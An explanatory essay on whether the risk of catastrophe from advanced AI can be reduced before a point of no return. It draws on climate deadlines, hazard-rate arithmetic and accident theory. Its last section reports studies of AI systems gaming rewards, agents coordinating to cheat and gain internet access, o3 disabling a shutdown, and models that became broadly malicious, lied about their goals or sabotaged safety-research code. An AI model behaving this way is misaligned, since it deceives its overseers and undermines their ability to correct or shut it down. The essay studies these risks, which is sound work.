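# Can the risk from advanced AI be reduced in time?

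## What does it mean to reduce the risk in time?

In debates about its dangers, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means general-purpose systems that write, plan, do research and operate other software, together with the more capable successors that companies intend to build. Researchers, governments and some developers worry that such systems could contribute to a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover, though they disagree widely about how likely that is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, says that loss of control over AI is of uncertain likelihood but could be extremely severe, and that managing this risk could require substantial preparation while the uncertainty lasts. Whether there is time for that preparation is a separate question from how likely the catastrophe is, and discussing it requires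 some additional terms.

Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, makes this more likely. Catastrophic misuse can happen without misalignment, when a person uses a working system to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. People could also lose influence gradually by handing decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. The 2026 assessment, as summarized by IISD, a sustainable-development institute,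 uses similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks (including risks to human autonomy). The categories overlap. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it.

Even very large harms can be reversible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) name three irreversible outcomes. The first is extinction, and the second is a collapse in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of events and every realistic means of regaining it, perhaps while living in material comfort. A world war or a global financial collapse does not count if people survive and enough working capacity and real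 decision-making power remain or can return. So an argument that AI could cause an irreversible disaster has to explain why humanity could not recover, not only how AI could cause severe disruption.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds on the definition by Bengio and colleagues, which covers cases where recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible". The impossible cases include futures in which people survive but can no longer change a bad situation. The two categories may be hard to distinguish in practice, because "impossible" can mean only that every known method of recovery is too costly for anyone to accept.

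### When it becomes too late

A person bitten by a rabid dog feels well for weeks. The vaccine works during those weeks but almost never after symptoms appear, so the last chance to save the patient comes before anyone can see the disease. That is the point of no return, the last moment at which the actions still available could avert a given outcome.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, brought the idea into discussions of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was writing about career plans. People were asking whether they could finish their training before AI took over, and he thought they had picked the wrong date. The date that matters is the day on which people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. Kokotajlo gives three ways in which this could happen before any machine holds power:

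- A developer has a superhuman AI agent in confinement, and nobody knows how to align it. Competitors will soon have their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. The actual takeover might take years more.
- Weaker systems spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve faster than safety techniques, and the profits create too much political opposition for anyone to slow the process.
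- AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that neither governments nor AI projects will take a warning seriously.

Kokotajlo gives no probabilities for these scenarios, but they show that the deadline can depend on politics and public attention as much as on what the machines can do. It also depends on who is acting, since a government that can close data centers has more time than a research group that can only publish. Kokotajlo allows that influence may be lost gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

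Climate research has a formal version. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, asked how late the world could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a target. They fitted a model with random variation to a large set of climate simulations, then let the share of renewable energy rise steadily from a chosen starting year. Their point of no return is the earliest starting year t for which

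P(warming in 2100 ≤ target, given a start in year t) < β,

where β is the probability of success that policy makers insist on. For a target of 2 degrees the dates came out as follows.

| How fast the renewable share rises | Point of no return, β = 67% | Point of no return, β = 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points a year | 2035 | 2022 |
| 5 percentage points a year | 2045 | 2032 |
| To 100 percent at once | 2051 | 2038 |

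Every cell assumes the same climate, so the 29-year range in deadlines comes only from differences in the speed of action and the tolerance for failure. New tools can also change the deadline. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, for example, moves the 2035 date to 2042. All of these dates fall at least 49 years before 2100, the year in which the outcome is judged.

Passing the point of no return also does not make failure certain. Aengenheyster and colleagues estimate that a world that starts the slowest policy in 2040 instead of 2035 still has a 47 percent chance of meeting the target. The point of no return is the date when the falling chance of success drops below a level that people have chosen. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to talk of tipping points, which they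 think oversimplifies varied natural and human systems and conveys urgency without a useful basis for action. Their warning also applies to points of no return, although these depend on the available remedies as well as the system itself. Anyone who names such a date for AI should say which outcome, which actions and what chance of success it assumes. AI has no equivalent of the climate simulations from which to calculate one. Even for climate, Aengenheyster and colleagues expect that people will probably recognize only in hindsight that a temperature threshold has been crossed, which they consider a reason for more caution.

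### The race between safeguard and deadline

The time available is the time from now to the point of no return. The response time is how long people need to notice a danger, agree that it is real, decide what to do and put a working safeguard in place. Mitigation is anything that lowers the chance or severity of a disaster. It is in time if the response time is shorter than the time available.

Aengenheyster and colleagues include construction time in their deadline. If renewables start at a 14 percent share and gain two percentage points a year, the switch takes 43 years, and their deadline is the last date for starting it. Counting those 43 years again as response time would be a mistake. For AI, it is simpler to include the time needed to build the safeguard in the response time, and to define the point of no return as the last moment at which a finished safeguard would still help.

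Nobody knows either length of time exactly, so the useful question is how probable it is that the safeguard comes first. Suppose that it arrives at a constant rate μ, so that the average wait is 1/μ, and that the point of no return arrives at a constant rate λ. The safeguard wins if it arrives at some time t and the point of no return has not arrived by then. Adding up over all values of t gives

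P(safeguard first) = ∫₀^∞ μe^(−μt) · e^(−λt) dt = μ/(λ + μ).

If a safeguard needs six years on average and the point of no return is four years away on average, then μ is 1/6, λ is 1/4, and the chance of being in time is 40 percent. Comparing only the averages would have made the effort look hopeless. The formula can also be used to compare the two remedies. Halving the safeguard's average wait to three years raises the chance to 57 percent, and so does doubling the average time to the point of no return to eight years.

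The 40 percent chance of success depends heavily on the assumptions. A constant rate means that the safeguard is as likely to arrive in the first month as in any later month that begins without it. But laws and research programs have stages that take a minimum time. If the safeguard takes exactly six years, while the point of no return stays random with an average of four, the chance of success falls to e^(−1.5), about 22 percent. If both times are fixed at their averages, it is zero. Much of the 40 percent therefore comes from the chance that the safeguard arrives early.

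The formula also treats the two arrivals as independent, but they may well be linked. If people can develop a safeguard only by studying very capable models, it cannot arrive before those models exist, and by then λ may have risen. Finally, the calculation covers only one danger and one safeguard that works completely on arrival. If there are three unrelated dangers, and the separate safeguard for each has a 40 percent chance of arriving in time, the chance that all three do is about 6 percent.

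Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar race as a gap between the capability of AI systems and the capacity of people and institutions to control them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than that capacity. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin. Comparing arrival times avoids the need for a scale, but it treats a safeguard as either present or absent.

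### Danger per month and danger per step

The rate λ is a hazard rate, which for a disaster is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to let AI advance, gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, which accumulates to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because once a catastrophe has happened, the remaining months add no further risk.

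A state hazard is a danger that accumulates with time spent in a risky condition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It gives the example that a large asteroid is more likely to have struck Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there has been another year in which it could. Running a powerful AI model is also a state hazard. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent each month, it is 11 percent over one year of operation and 21 percent over two.

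Step hazard comes with each advance in capability, however slowly people make it. The standard example is training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If each new generation of models carries a step hazard of 0.05, four generations add up to 0.20, which is an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, whether a company builds them in one year or in eight. Gan compares the two kinds of hazard to the dangers of mountaineering, which come with every day spent high up and every stretch climbed.

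Delay affects state hazard, the risk that builds up while existing models are in use, differently from step hazard, the risk that comes with each advance. Slower progress spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. By this reasoning alone, delay is worthwhile only if people use the added months to make the present model or the next step safer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) similarly argue that halting technological development in general is safe only if no risky technology exists yet. Once one does, further development can also lower the risk, by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making societies rich enough to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically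 above zero.

### Foreseen or not, preventable or not

The race formula applies only if somebody knows which danger to guard against and there is a safeguard to build. Often, at least one of these conditions isn't met.

Frost damage to water pipes is both foreseeable and preventable. Householders know that frost will come and that insulation prevents the damage, so all that matters is whether they fit it before the first cold night. A hurricane can be forecast days ahead but not stopped, so mitigation can only reduce the severity of the harm. Being in time then means moving people out of the way before the hurricane reaches land.

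An electrical fault in a kitchen appliance, by contrast, is unforeseen but still preventable. Nobody knows which appliance will fail, but a circuit breaker cuts the current whatever the cause. There is no time to install one after the fault occurs, so someone has to pay for a general safeguard before there is any particular danger to point to, which makes it hard to sell. Other disasters are neither foreseen nor preventable, at least for the people they strike. If a driver has a first seizure at the wheel and swerves into an oncoming car, the family in that car can do nothing about the collision. How badly they are injured depends on their seat belts and the distance to a hospital.

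Whether a disaster can be prevented may change over time. Research may reveal a danger early enough for someone to act, but after the point of no return, nobody can prevent the disaster. Some accident theorists hold that complex technologies will always produce failures that nobody foresaw. If they are right, general safeguards and the capacity to recover will matter no matter how good forecasts become.

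### One blow or slow erosion

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that a single disaster with a single deadline, the case considered so far, is only part of the danger. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls a catastrophe decisive if it is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The familiar example is a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks and gathers resources for a goal nobody meant it to have. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions. Society can survive each one, but together they weaken its resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

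A decisive catastrophe has a single source that reaches into finance, energy, manufacturing and communications at once and becomes harder to stop with every resource it gains. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each damage their own part of society, and the damage spreads and compounds where those parts depend on one another. In Kasirzadeh's hypothetical 2040, AI-made falsehoods have ruined public debate, household devices have become entry points for attackers, governments watch everyone, and automation has removed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful populations riot, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

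The scenario is a thought experiment, and it is weaker than the general idea. Her hypothesis is that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the trigger she chooses would be a historic disaster even in a healthy one. She answers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that no earlier civilization was so tightly connected across the globe. Connection does help failures spread, as she says the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But the world recovered from the pandemic, so it offers little support for the claim that a collapse would be permanent.

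Even so, the distinction changes what "in time" means. Against a decisive catastrophe, the safeguard has to be complete and working before one particular system escapes control, and a measure that arrives a month later may be useless. The race formula fits this case fairly well. Against an accumulative catastrophe, success depends on whether repair keeps pace with damage. Imagine a society with ten units of resilience that loses two a year. It reaches the threshold after five years. Repairs worth one unit a year, begun at once, double that to ten years. The same repairs begun after four years add only one year, while repairs worth two units a year prevent the society from ever reaching the threshold if they start before the fifth year ends. Late and partial measures can therefore still help. But no single event marks the deadline, and the timing of the trigger is a poor guide to when the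 chance to prevent the catastrophe was lost. Permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe it, may not even have a trigger, because authority can pass to AI systems and people can lose the practical means of taking it back without an acute disaster.

Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks call for central control over the most advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with a capacity for rapid emergency response. Accumulative risks, she argues, call for many bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators look for strains building up across the banking system. She answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that their complexity is the reason to monitor them. This monitoring would need estimates of the critical thresholds, which she leaves to later work.

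## Why can some disasters not be foreseen or stopped?

People who investigate a disaster usually look for a warning that somebody missed. The British sociologist Barry Turner helped establish this approach in the 1970s, when he found unheeded warnings before the man-made disasters he studied and called such events failures of foresight. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, John Downer (2010) argues that some accidents are different because nobody could have told their warning signs apart from the minor irregularities of a working machine. A small fault may matter only in combination with others, or the theory engineers use to interpret it may be mistaken. Even a danger that experts understand well can strike at a time nobody can predict, or move too fast for anyone to stop.

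### Small failures that combine

In 1979 over half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The accident began when moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. Valves on the backup supply were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator light showed the wrong position. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, writes that three of the four failures had happened before, and that the staff could easily have handled any of them alone. Facing all four together, the operators misread the situation, followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made the accident worse. According to Perrow, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight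 that saved the rest of the core.

Perrow built a general theory on this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984). By "normal" he means that such accidents follow from how a system works, not that they are common. Two properties make a system prone to these accidents. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. An assembly line is linear, because a fault in the middle has no unexpected effect near the end. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher, while a dam is linear but tightly coupled. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so failures can interact and spread before anyone understands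 them or can intervene.

More testing cannot remove the problem, because there are too many combinations of failures to test. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and more than 41 billion possible sets of four. Suppose a billion of these combinations each have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident over the plant's life. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. An accident can therefore be likely even when engineers are right that each combination is too improbable to worry about. Extra safeguards add parts and therefore more combinations. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device.

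Perrow also thinks the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and respond fast enough. But if the system is also complex, the people closest to the equipment need discretion, because only they can make sense of an odd interaction. He found no clear way to provide both, short of an expensive redesign.

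Perrow's theory is better at explaining how a system can fail without a serious error than at predicting which industries will have accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous part of his chart, although both have low accident rates, and put mining, which has historically been deadly, in a safer part. Total accident rates are an imperfect test because the theory covers only accidents that arise from interacting failures. But Perrow conceded that he may have judged how complex and coupled a system was partly by how often it failed, which is a more serious problem.

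### Tests that share the designers' mistake

On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. A flight attendant died, but the pilots managed to land. The accident had a single cause, metal fatigue, which engineers had studied for over a century. So it wasn't a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and by his reasoning somebody should have been able to prevent it.

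Boeing had designed the fuselage to fail safely. Straps divided the metal skin into panels 10 inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and open a small flap, releasing the cabin pressure gently. The design could tolerate a crack of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed no crack could grow from invisible to that length between inspections. But on this aircraft, many tiny cracks had formed along a row of rivets, and they suddenly joined into one.

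Downer explains that the tests had missed this danger because they relied on the same beliefs as the design. Engineers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section of fuselage. The skin flapped open as planned. They also expected fatigue to depend mainly on the number of flights, so they pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, and found no major cracks. But that fuselage was new, well bonded and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, and salt water had crept between its poorly bonded sheets and corroded them. To design a test that revealed the danger, someone would have had to suspect that age, salt and poor bonding mattered together.

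Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technical assumption that proves wrong even though people had good reasons to hold it. Such accidents are more likely in new kinds of technology, where engineers have less experience. They are also likely to recur, unlike the exact coincidence at Three Mile Island, because every machine built on the mistaken assumption shares the flaw. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other from the same kind of metal fatigue. Investigators found the cause only after the second crash, when they recovered the wreckage. Engineers learn a great deal from an epistemic accident if their industry survives it and they can study what happened.

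Aloha 243 can be interpreted in other ways. US investigators blamed the airline's maintenance, and the airline replied that it had followed the rules. Downer answers that his argument doesn't depend on this case. He argues that if even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, and some accidents come from mistaken beliefs, then epistemic accidents must exist. That is convincing, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Some tests are also still more likely than others to reveal unexpected problems. Boeing could have tested a corroded aircraft from a wet climate, at some expense, without knowing exactly what it would find.

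### Known dangers without a date

Seismologists know which faults are dangerous and roughly how often they slip, but they cannot predict the day of the next large earthquake. They can therefore justify permanent safeguards but cannot give a timely warning. Suppose a fault produces a large earthquake every hundred years on average, at a constant hazard rate. The chance of one within 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 percent, which is high enough to justify a strict building code. The chance in any given week is about 1 in 5,000, which is too low to justify evacuating a city.

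Better instruments could sometimes narrow down when a disaster will happen. Aircraft inspectors can find cracks as small as 0.04 inches, but an engineer whom Downer quotes says that before cracking begins, nobody can tell whether it will start in 20 years or tomorrow. In other cases the obstacle is logical. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* (2005), gives the example of a financial bubble. If investors learned from a public forecast that prices would collapse in June, they would sell at once, and the earlier collapse would make the forecast false. Dupuy adds that nobody can predict events that depend on future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. This does not rule out estimating how soon some discovery of that kind will come.

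### Processes faster than the response

A disaster can also be impossible to stop even when its cause is predictable and its start is visible. Dupuy describes ecosystems that absorb damage for a long time with little visible change, then cross a threshold and collapse. By the time people notice the danger, it is too late to prevent the collapse. Other processes grow faster the larger they get, which leaves little time to stop them once they are noticed. If something doubles every day and people first notice it at 1 percent of the size at which it becomes unstoppable, they have less than seven days to act. A detector ten times as sensitive gives them only about three more. If a decision takes a month, neither detector gives enough warning, so the safeguard has to be in place before the process begins.

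*Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) recounts that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt was already worried in 1958 that scientists had moved from observing nature to starting new natural processes, some of them irreversible, whose outcome they could not predict.

People may still have time to escape a disaster they cannot stop, such as a hurricane. Perrow contrasts two dam disasters. At Vaiont in Italy, the people below had no warning, and by his count 3,000 died. When the Teton dam failed in the United States, people had a few hours' warning, and only a few died.

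### Knowing without believing

Even when people foresee a disaster and have the means to prevent it, they may do nothing. Dupuy thinks the main obstacle is disbelief rather than a lack of evidence, and that people can know a catastrophe is coming without believing it. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who thought war with Germany was both probable and impossible until it broke out in August 1914. He also cites a researcher who found that communities tend to recognize a risk only to the extent that they think it can be solved. These examples show that disbelief is real, but not that it matters more than honest disagreement or the sacrifices that acting requires.

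Dupuy argues that a future catastrophe never seems quite real because people ordinarily picture the future as a set of branches, with the catastrophe on only some of them. He proposes that they treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and look back on the present from beyond it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that they are the dead and that the catastrophe took place tomorrow. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false."

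Dupuy acknowledges that the proposal seems to refute itself. If the prophecy leads people to prevent the catastrophe, then the catastrophe was never part of the future. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that a forecaster announces, and f(p) the actual probability after people respond to the forecast. The forecast can be accurate only if p = f(p). If people do nothing when the announced probability is 0 and prevent the catastrophe when it is 1, then f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so both forecasts are false.

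Dupuy's solution is to add "barring an accident." Prevention fails with some small probability ε, which keeps the catastrophe in the future and makes the threat effective. He insists that the future contains the catastrophe as an accident, somewhat as a quantum system can be in two states at once, and that the failure is not just one branch among others.

Dupuy's solution is coherent if ε is an ordinary probability, but then it doesn't have the effect he wants. Suppose ε is 1 percent. If people act only when they think the catastrophe is certain, they will ignore an honest forecast of 1 percent, and the disaster will happen. If 1 percent is enough to make them act, they don't need to think of the catastrophe as fated. Forecasts can also be accurate in branching time. If each percentage point of announced risk leads people to remove ten points of actual risk, then p = 1 − 10p, and the forecaster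 can truthfully announce 1/11, or about 9 percent. The comparison with quantum mechanics doesn't explain why people who know the odds are 99 to 1 in their favor would behave as if they were doomed. Dupuy does have a point that some danger must remain visible, because people who thought prevention was perfect might stop paying for it.

The parable suggests a version that works better, in which Noah treats the flood as certain but leaves open who will drown. The ark the carpenter helps build can't stop the flood, but it can prevent the deaths. Engineers similarly design a building as if an earthquake were sure to come.

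### When prevention works

People who heed a warning and avert a disaster may later conclude that there was nothing to avert, which is known as the prevention paradox. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster they warned of does not happen, because "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

The Y2K bug is one example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that at the start of 2000 computers would read the date as 1900 and fail all over the world. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, and little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Perrow partly agrees with both. He writes that the repairs apparently prevented a worldwide accident, but that the failures that did occur, in cash machines, power plants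 and traffic lights, stayed isolated. The world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

The quiet New Year could hardly settle the dispute by itself. Suppose an observer had thought the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that if it was real, repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing an otherwise certain disaster. After nothing happened, the observer should put the probability that the danger had been real at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or 47 percent, only slightly below the original 50 percent. This also protects bad forecasters, because they can claim credit whenever a disaster they predicted does not occur.

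Better evidence comes from systems that nobody repaired, faults that engineers found during the repairs, and near misses. In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. None became a catastrophe, because the other necessary conditions were missing, but the count showed that the danger was real even without a similar disaster in the United States.

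### Organizations that seldom fail

Some organizations run hazardous systems for decades with very few serious accidents. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers to find out how. In their high-reliability theory, these organizations avoid accidents through habits such as worrying about possible failures, being reluctant to accept simple explanations and letting the people with the most expertise decide. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes, says that the theory's supporters do not naively assume perfect rationality.

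According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), Perrow replies that normal accidents remain inevitable whether or not an organization follows these practices. Good habits can reduce the number of small failures, but people still cannot foresee every way the remaining ones might combine. Sagan compared both theories with the record of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and rivalry between groups kept people from learning from their mistakes.

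Yet Leveson and colleagues observe that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and they say that Sagan's near misses could be evidence of either luck or good defenses. The record doesn't settle which, because 60 years without an accident is long enough to rule out frequent disasters but not to tell a rare disaster from an impossible one. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 percent a year, there would be a 55 percent chance of going 60 years without one. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance would be about 5 percent.

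Leveson and colleagues think that both sides misjudged the systems they were debating. They think air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the ships can delay or divert their planes. These organizations therefore show that engineers can often make a dangerous activity less tightly coupled, although the result may be less efficient. They are not evidence that good habits can make a tightly coupled, complex system safe.

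Such records also took a long time to build. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on these organizations, notes that all of them needed many years to reach the performance researchers observed. US law had provided for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots since 1926. In a later paper, Downer argues that the calculations regulators use to predict a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle, but work in practice for reasons specific to aviation. Aircraft makers change their designs cautiously, so they can keep using lessons from decades of crashes. An industry that changes its technology quickly, or must avoid even one crash, has fewer past failures to learn from.

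### From some disasters to this one

Perrow and Downer both think that some accidents are unavoidable, but neither thinks that most are. Perrow blames Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on large, avoidable mistakes. Hopkins's *The limits of normal accident theory* criticizes Perrow's theory for covering only a very small category of accidents. The fact that some disasters are unavoidable does not prove that a disaster from advanced AI would be. If one danger in ten were unavoidable and nobody could tell which, the other nine could still be prevented. Past success in preventing disasters does not prove that the next one is preventable, either.

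A normal accident is unavoidable only if people keep running the system as it is. Perrow wants society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could do the most harm. An accident that is inevitable in the long run may still be unlikely in any period that matters. A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year would eventually melt down if it ran forever, but the chance over 40 years is about 0.4 percent.

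Damage can be preventable even when its trigger is unforeseeable. Perrow lists what a chemical catastrophe requires: a large amount of poisonous or explosive material, the right wind or a spark, and people nearby who have no warning and get no effective help. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there. Keeping homes away from a plant helps whatever the cause of the failure, as does fitting a circuit breaker. Separation works less well when the harm can spread everywhere, because then there is no safe distance.

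The features of a technology suggest which of these problems to expect from it. For advanced AI the fit is uneven.

| Reason for surprise or failure | Features that make it likely | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures combine | Many parts with hidden interactions and little slack | Likely where AI systems act on one another's output without human checks |
| Accepted knowledge is wrong | New designs, little experience, tests that differ from actual use | A close fit, since developers must infer how a new model will behave in use from how it behaves in tests |
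| The date is unpredictable | A known cause with a random trigger or a hidden buildup | Fits dangers that people have already described, such as help with a biological weapon |
| The process outruns the response | Rapid growth, late detection, no means of containment | Possible if systems copy or improve themselves faster than people can intervene |

According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, the mathematician John von Neumann conjectured in 1948 that above a certain level of complexity, a machine's structure is simpler than any description of what the machine can do. Its builder would then be as helpless before it as before a complex natural phenomenon. Von Neumann was discussing networks of artificial neurons, and today's AI models are very large networks of this general kind. Their developers know a model's exact structure but still have to run it to find out much of what it does.

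Coupling is easier to change. A company can decide how much an AI system may do without approval, how many other systems depend on it, and whether people can go back to an older version. The novelty of the technology is harder to remove by design. Engineers can usually learn from epistemic accidents, but with AI they may not get the chance. They found the flaw in the Comet airliner only after a second crash. If the first accident with an AI system were irreversible, engineers could correct the mistaken assumption in time only if a smaller failure had already revealed it.

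## Which dangers of advanced AI can be foreseen?

AI systems have already failed in the laboratory in many small ways. Theorists described some of these failures years before anyone observed them, while other failures surprised almost every researcher who heard about them. Comparing the two groups helps show what kinds of harm people can expect from more capable systems, but it is less useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which informed people put anywhere from about 5 percent to more than 95 percent.

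### Failures that theorists expected

Developers train an AI system by having it adjust itself to raise a score. The score only approximates what they want, so a system can learn to raise it without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2016 Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues included this in a list of practical problems in AI safety. The same year, OpenAI trained a program to collect points in a boat-racing game, and the program drove in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The problem has lasted. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report that groups of AI agents coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. (So8res is the screen name of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which campaigns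 against building superintelligence.)

Theorists also expected AI systems to resist being switched off. Their argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that staying on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well may do both even if nobody asked it to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this doesn't mean every capable system must do so. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model disabled the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when it was told to allow the shutdown, and far more often when it wasn't. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, so the models may have been interpreting ambiguous instructions rather than protecting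 themselves.

In 2026 Anthropic ran simulations with models from six developers, including its own, to look for harmful behavior by AI agents. A deliberate search like this can show that a behavior is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

The theorists deserve some credit, though their predictions were general. They predicted that AI systems would exploit flaws in how they were scored, which is easier than predicting which flaws they would exploit. People also remember successful predictions better than failed ones. In 2022, for example, some researchers expected models to start reasoning in a code nobody could read, and that prediction has held up poorly so far.

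### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, extra training on 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user who seemed to know little about programming asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions on other subjects. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It gave malicious advice, and when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis and explained each choice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behavior had produced many unrelated kinds.

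Evans described his team's search for the cause in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that produces a podcast. When the team removed the security holes from the code, the effect disappeared. It mostly disappeared when they kept the holes but had the user ask for them for a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore did not explain the effect, which seemed to depend on the assistant quietly harming someone who trusted it. Weaker models showed much less of the effect on this data, perhaps because they could not recognize what was wrong with the behavior.

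Evans has a partial explanation. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and further training then shapes the character of the assistant it plays. If broadly malicious characters are 20 times as common in that writing as characters who are malicious only about computer code, the model starts out 20 times as likely to play a broadly malicious one. Both kinds would write the insecure code, so training on it doesn't change that ratio. But neural networks can also memorize narrow habits, and Evans says nobody fully understands why this one spread.

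He knows of no theory that predicted the result. Before revealing it, his team asked other researchers in a small survey what they thought would happen, and they did not expect it. Asking first was important because many results seem obvious afterward.

The original experiment was artificial, so a team at Anthropic tried something closer to how the company trains its own models. They rewarded a Claude model for completing coding tasks, including some where it could earn the reward by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became deceptive in ways unrelated to code. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless. When the team had it work on actual safety-research code, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

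The effect has also appeared by accident. Anthropic keeps some internal models that answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what a model without safeguards could do. According to Evans, some of these models turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own. Staff had been using them to help develop later models.

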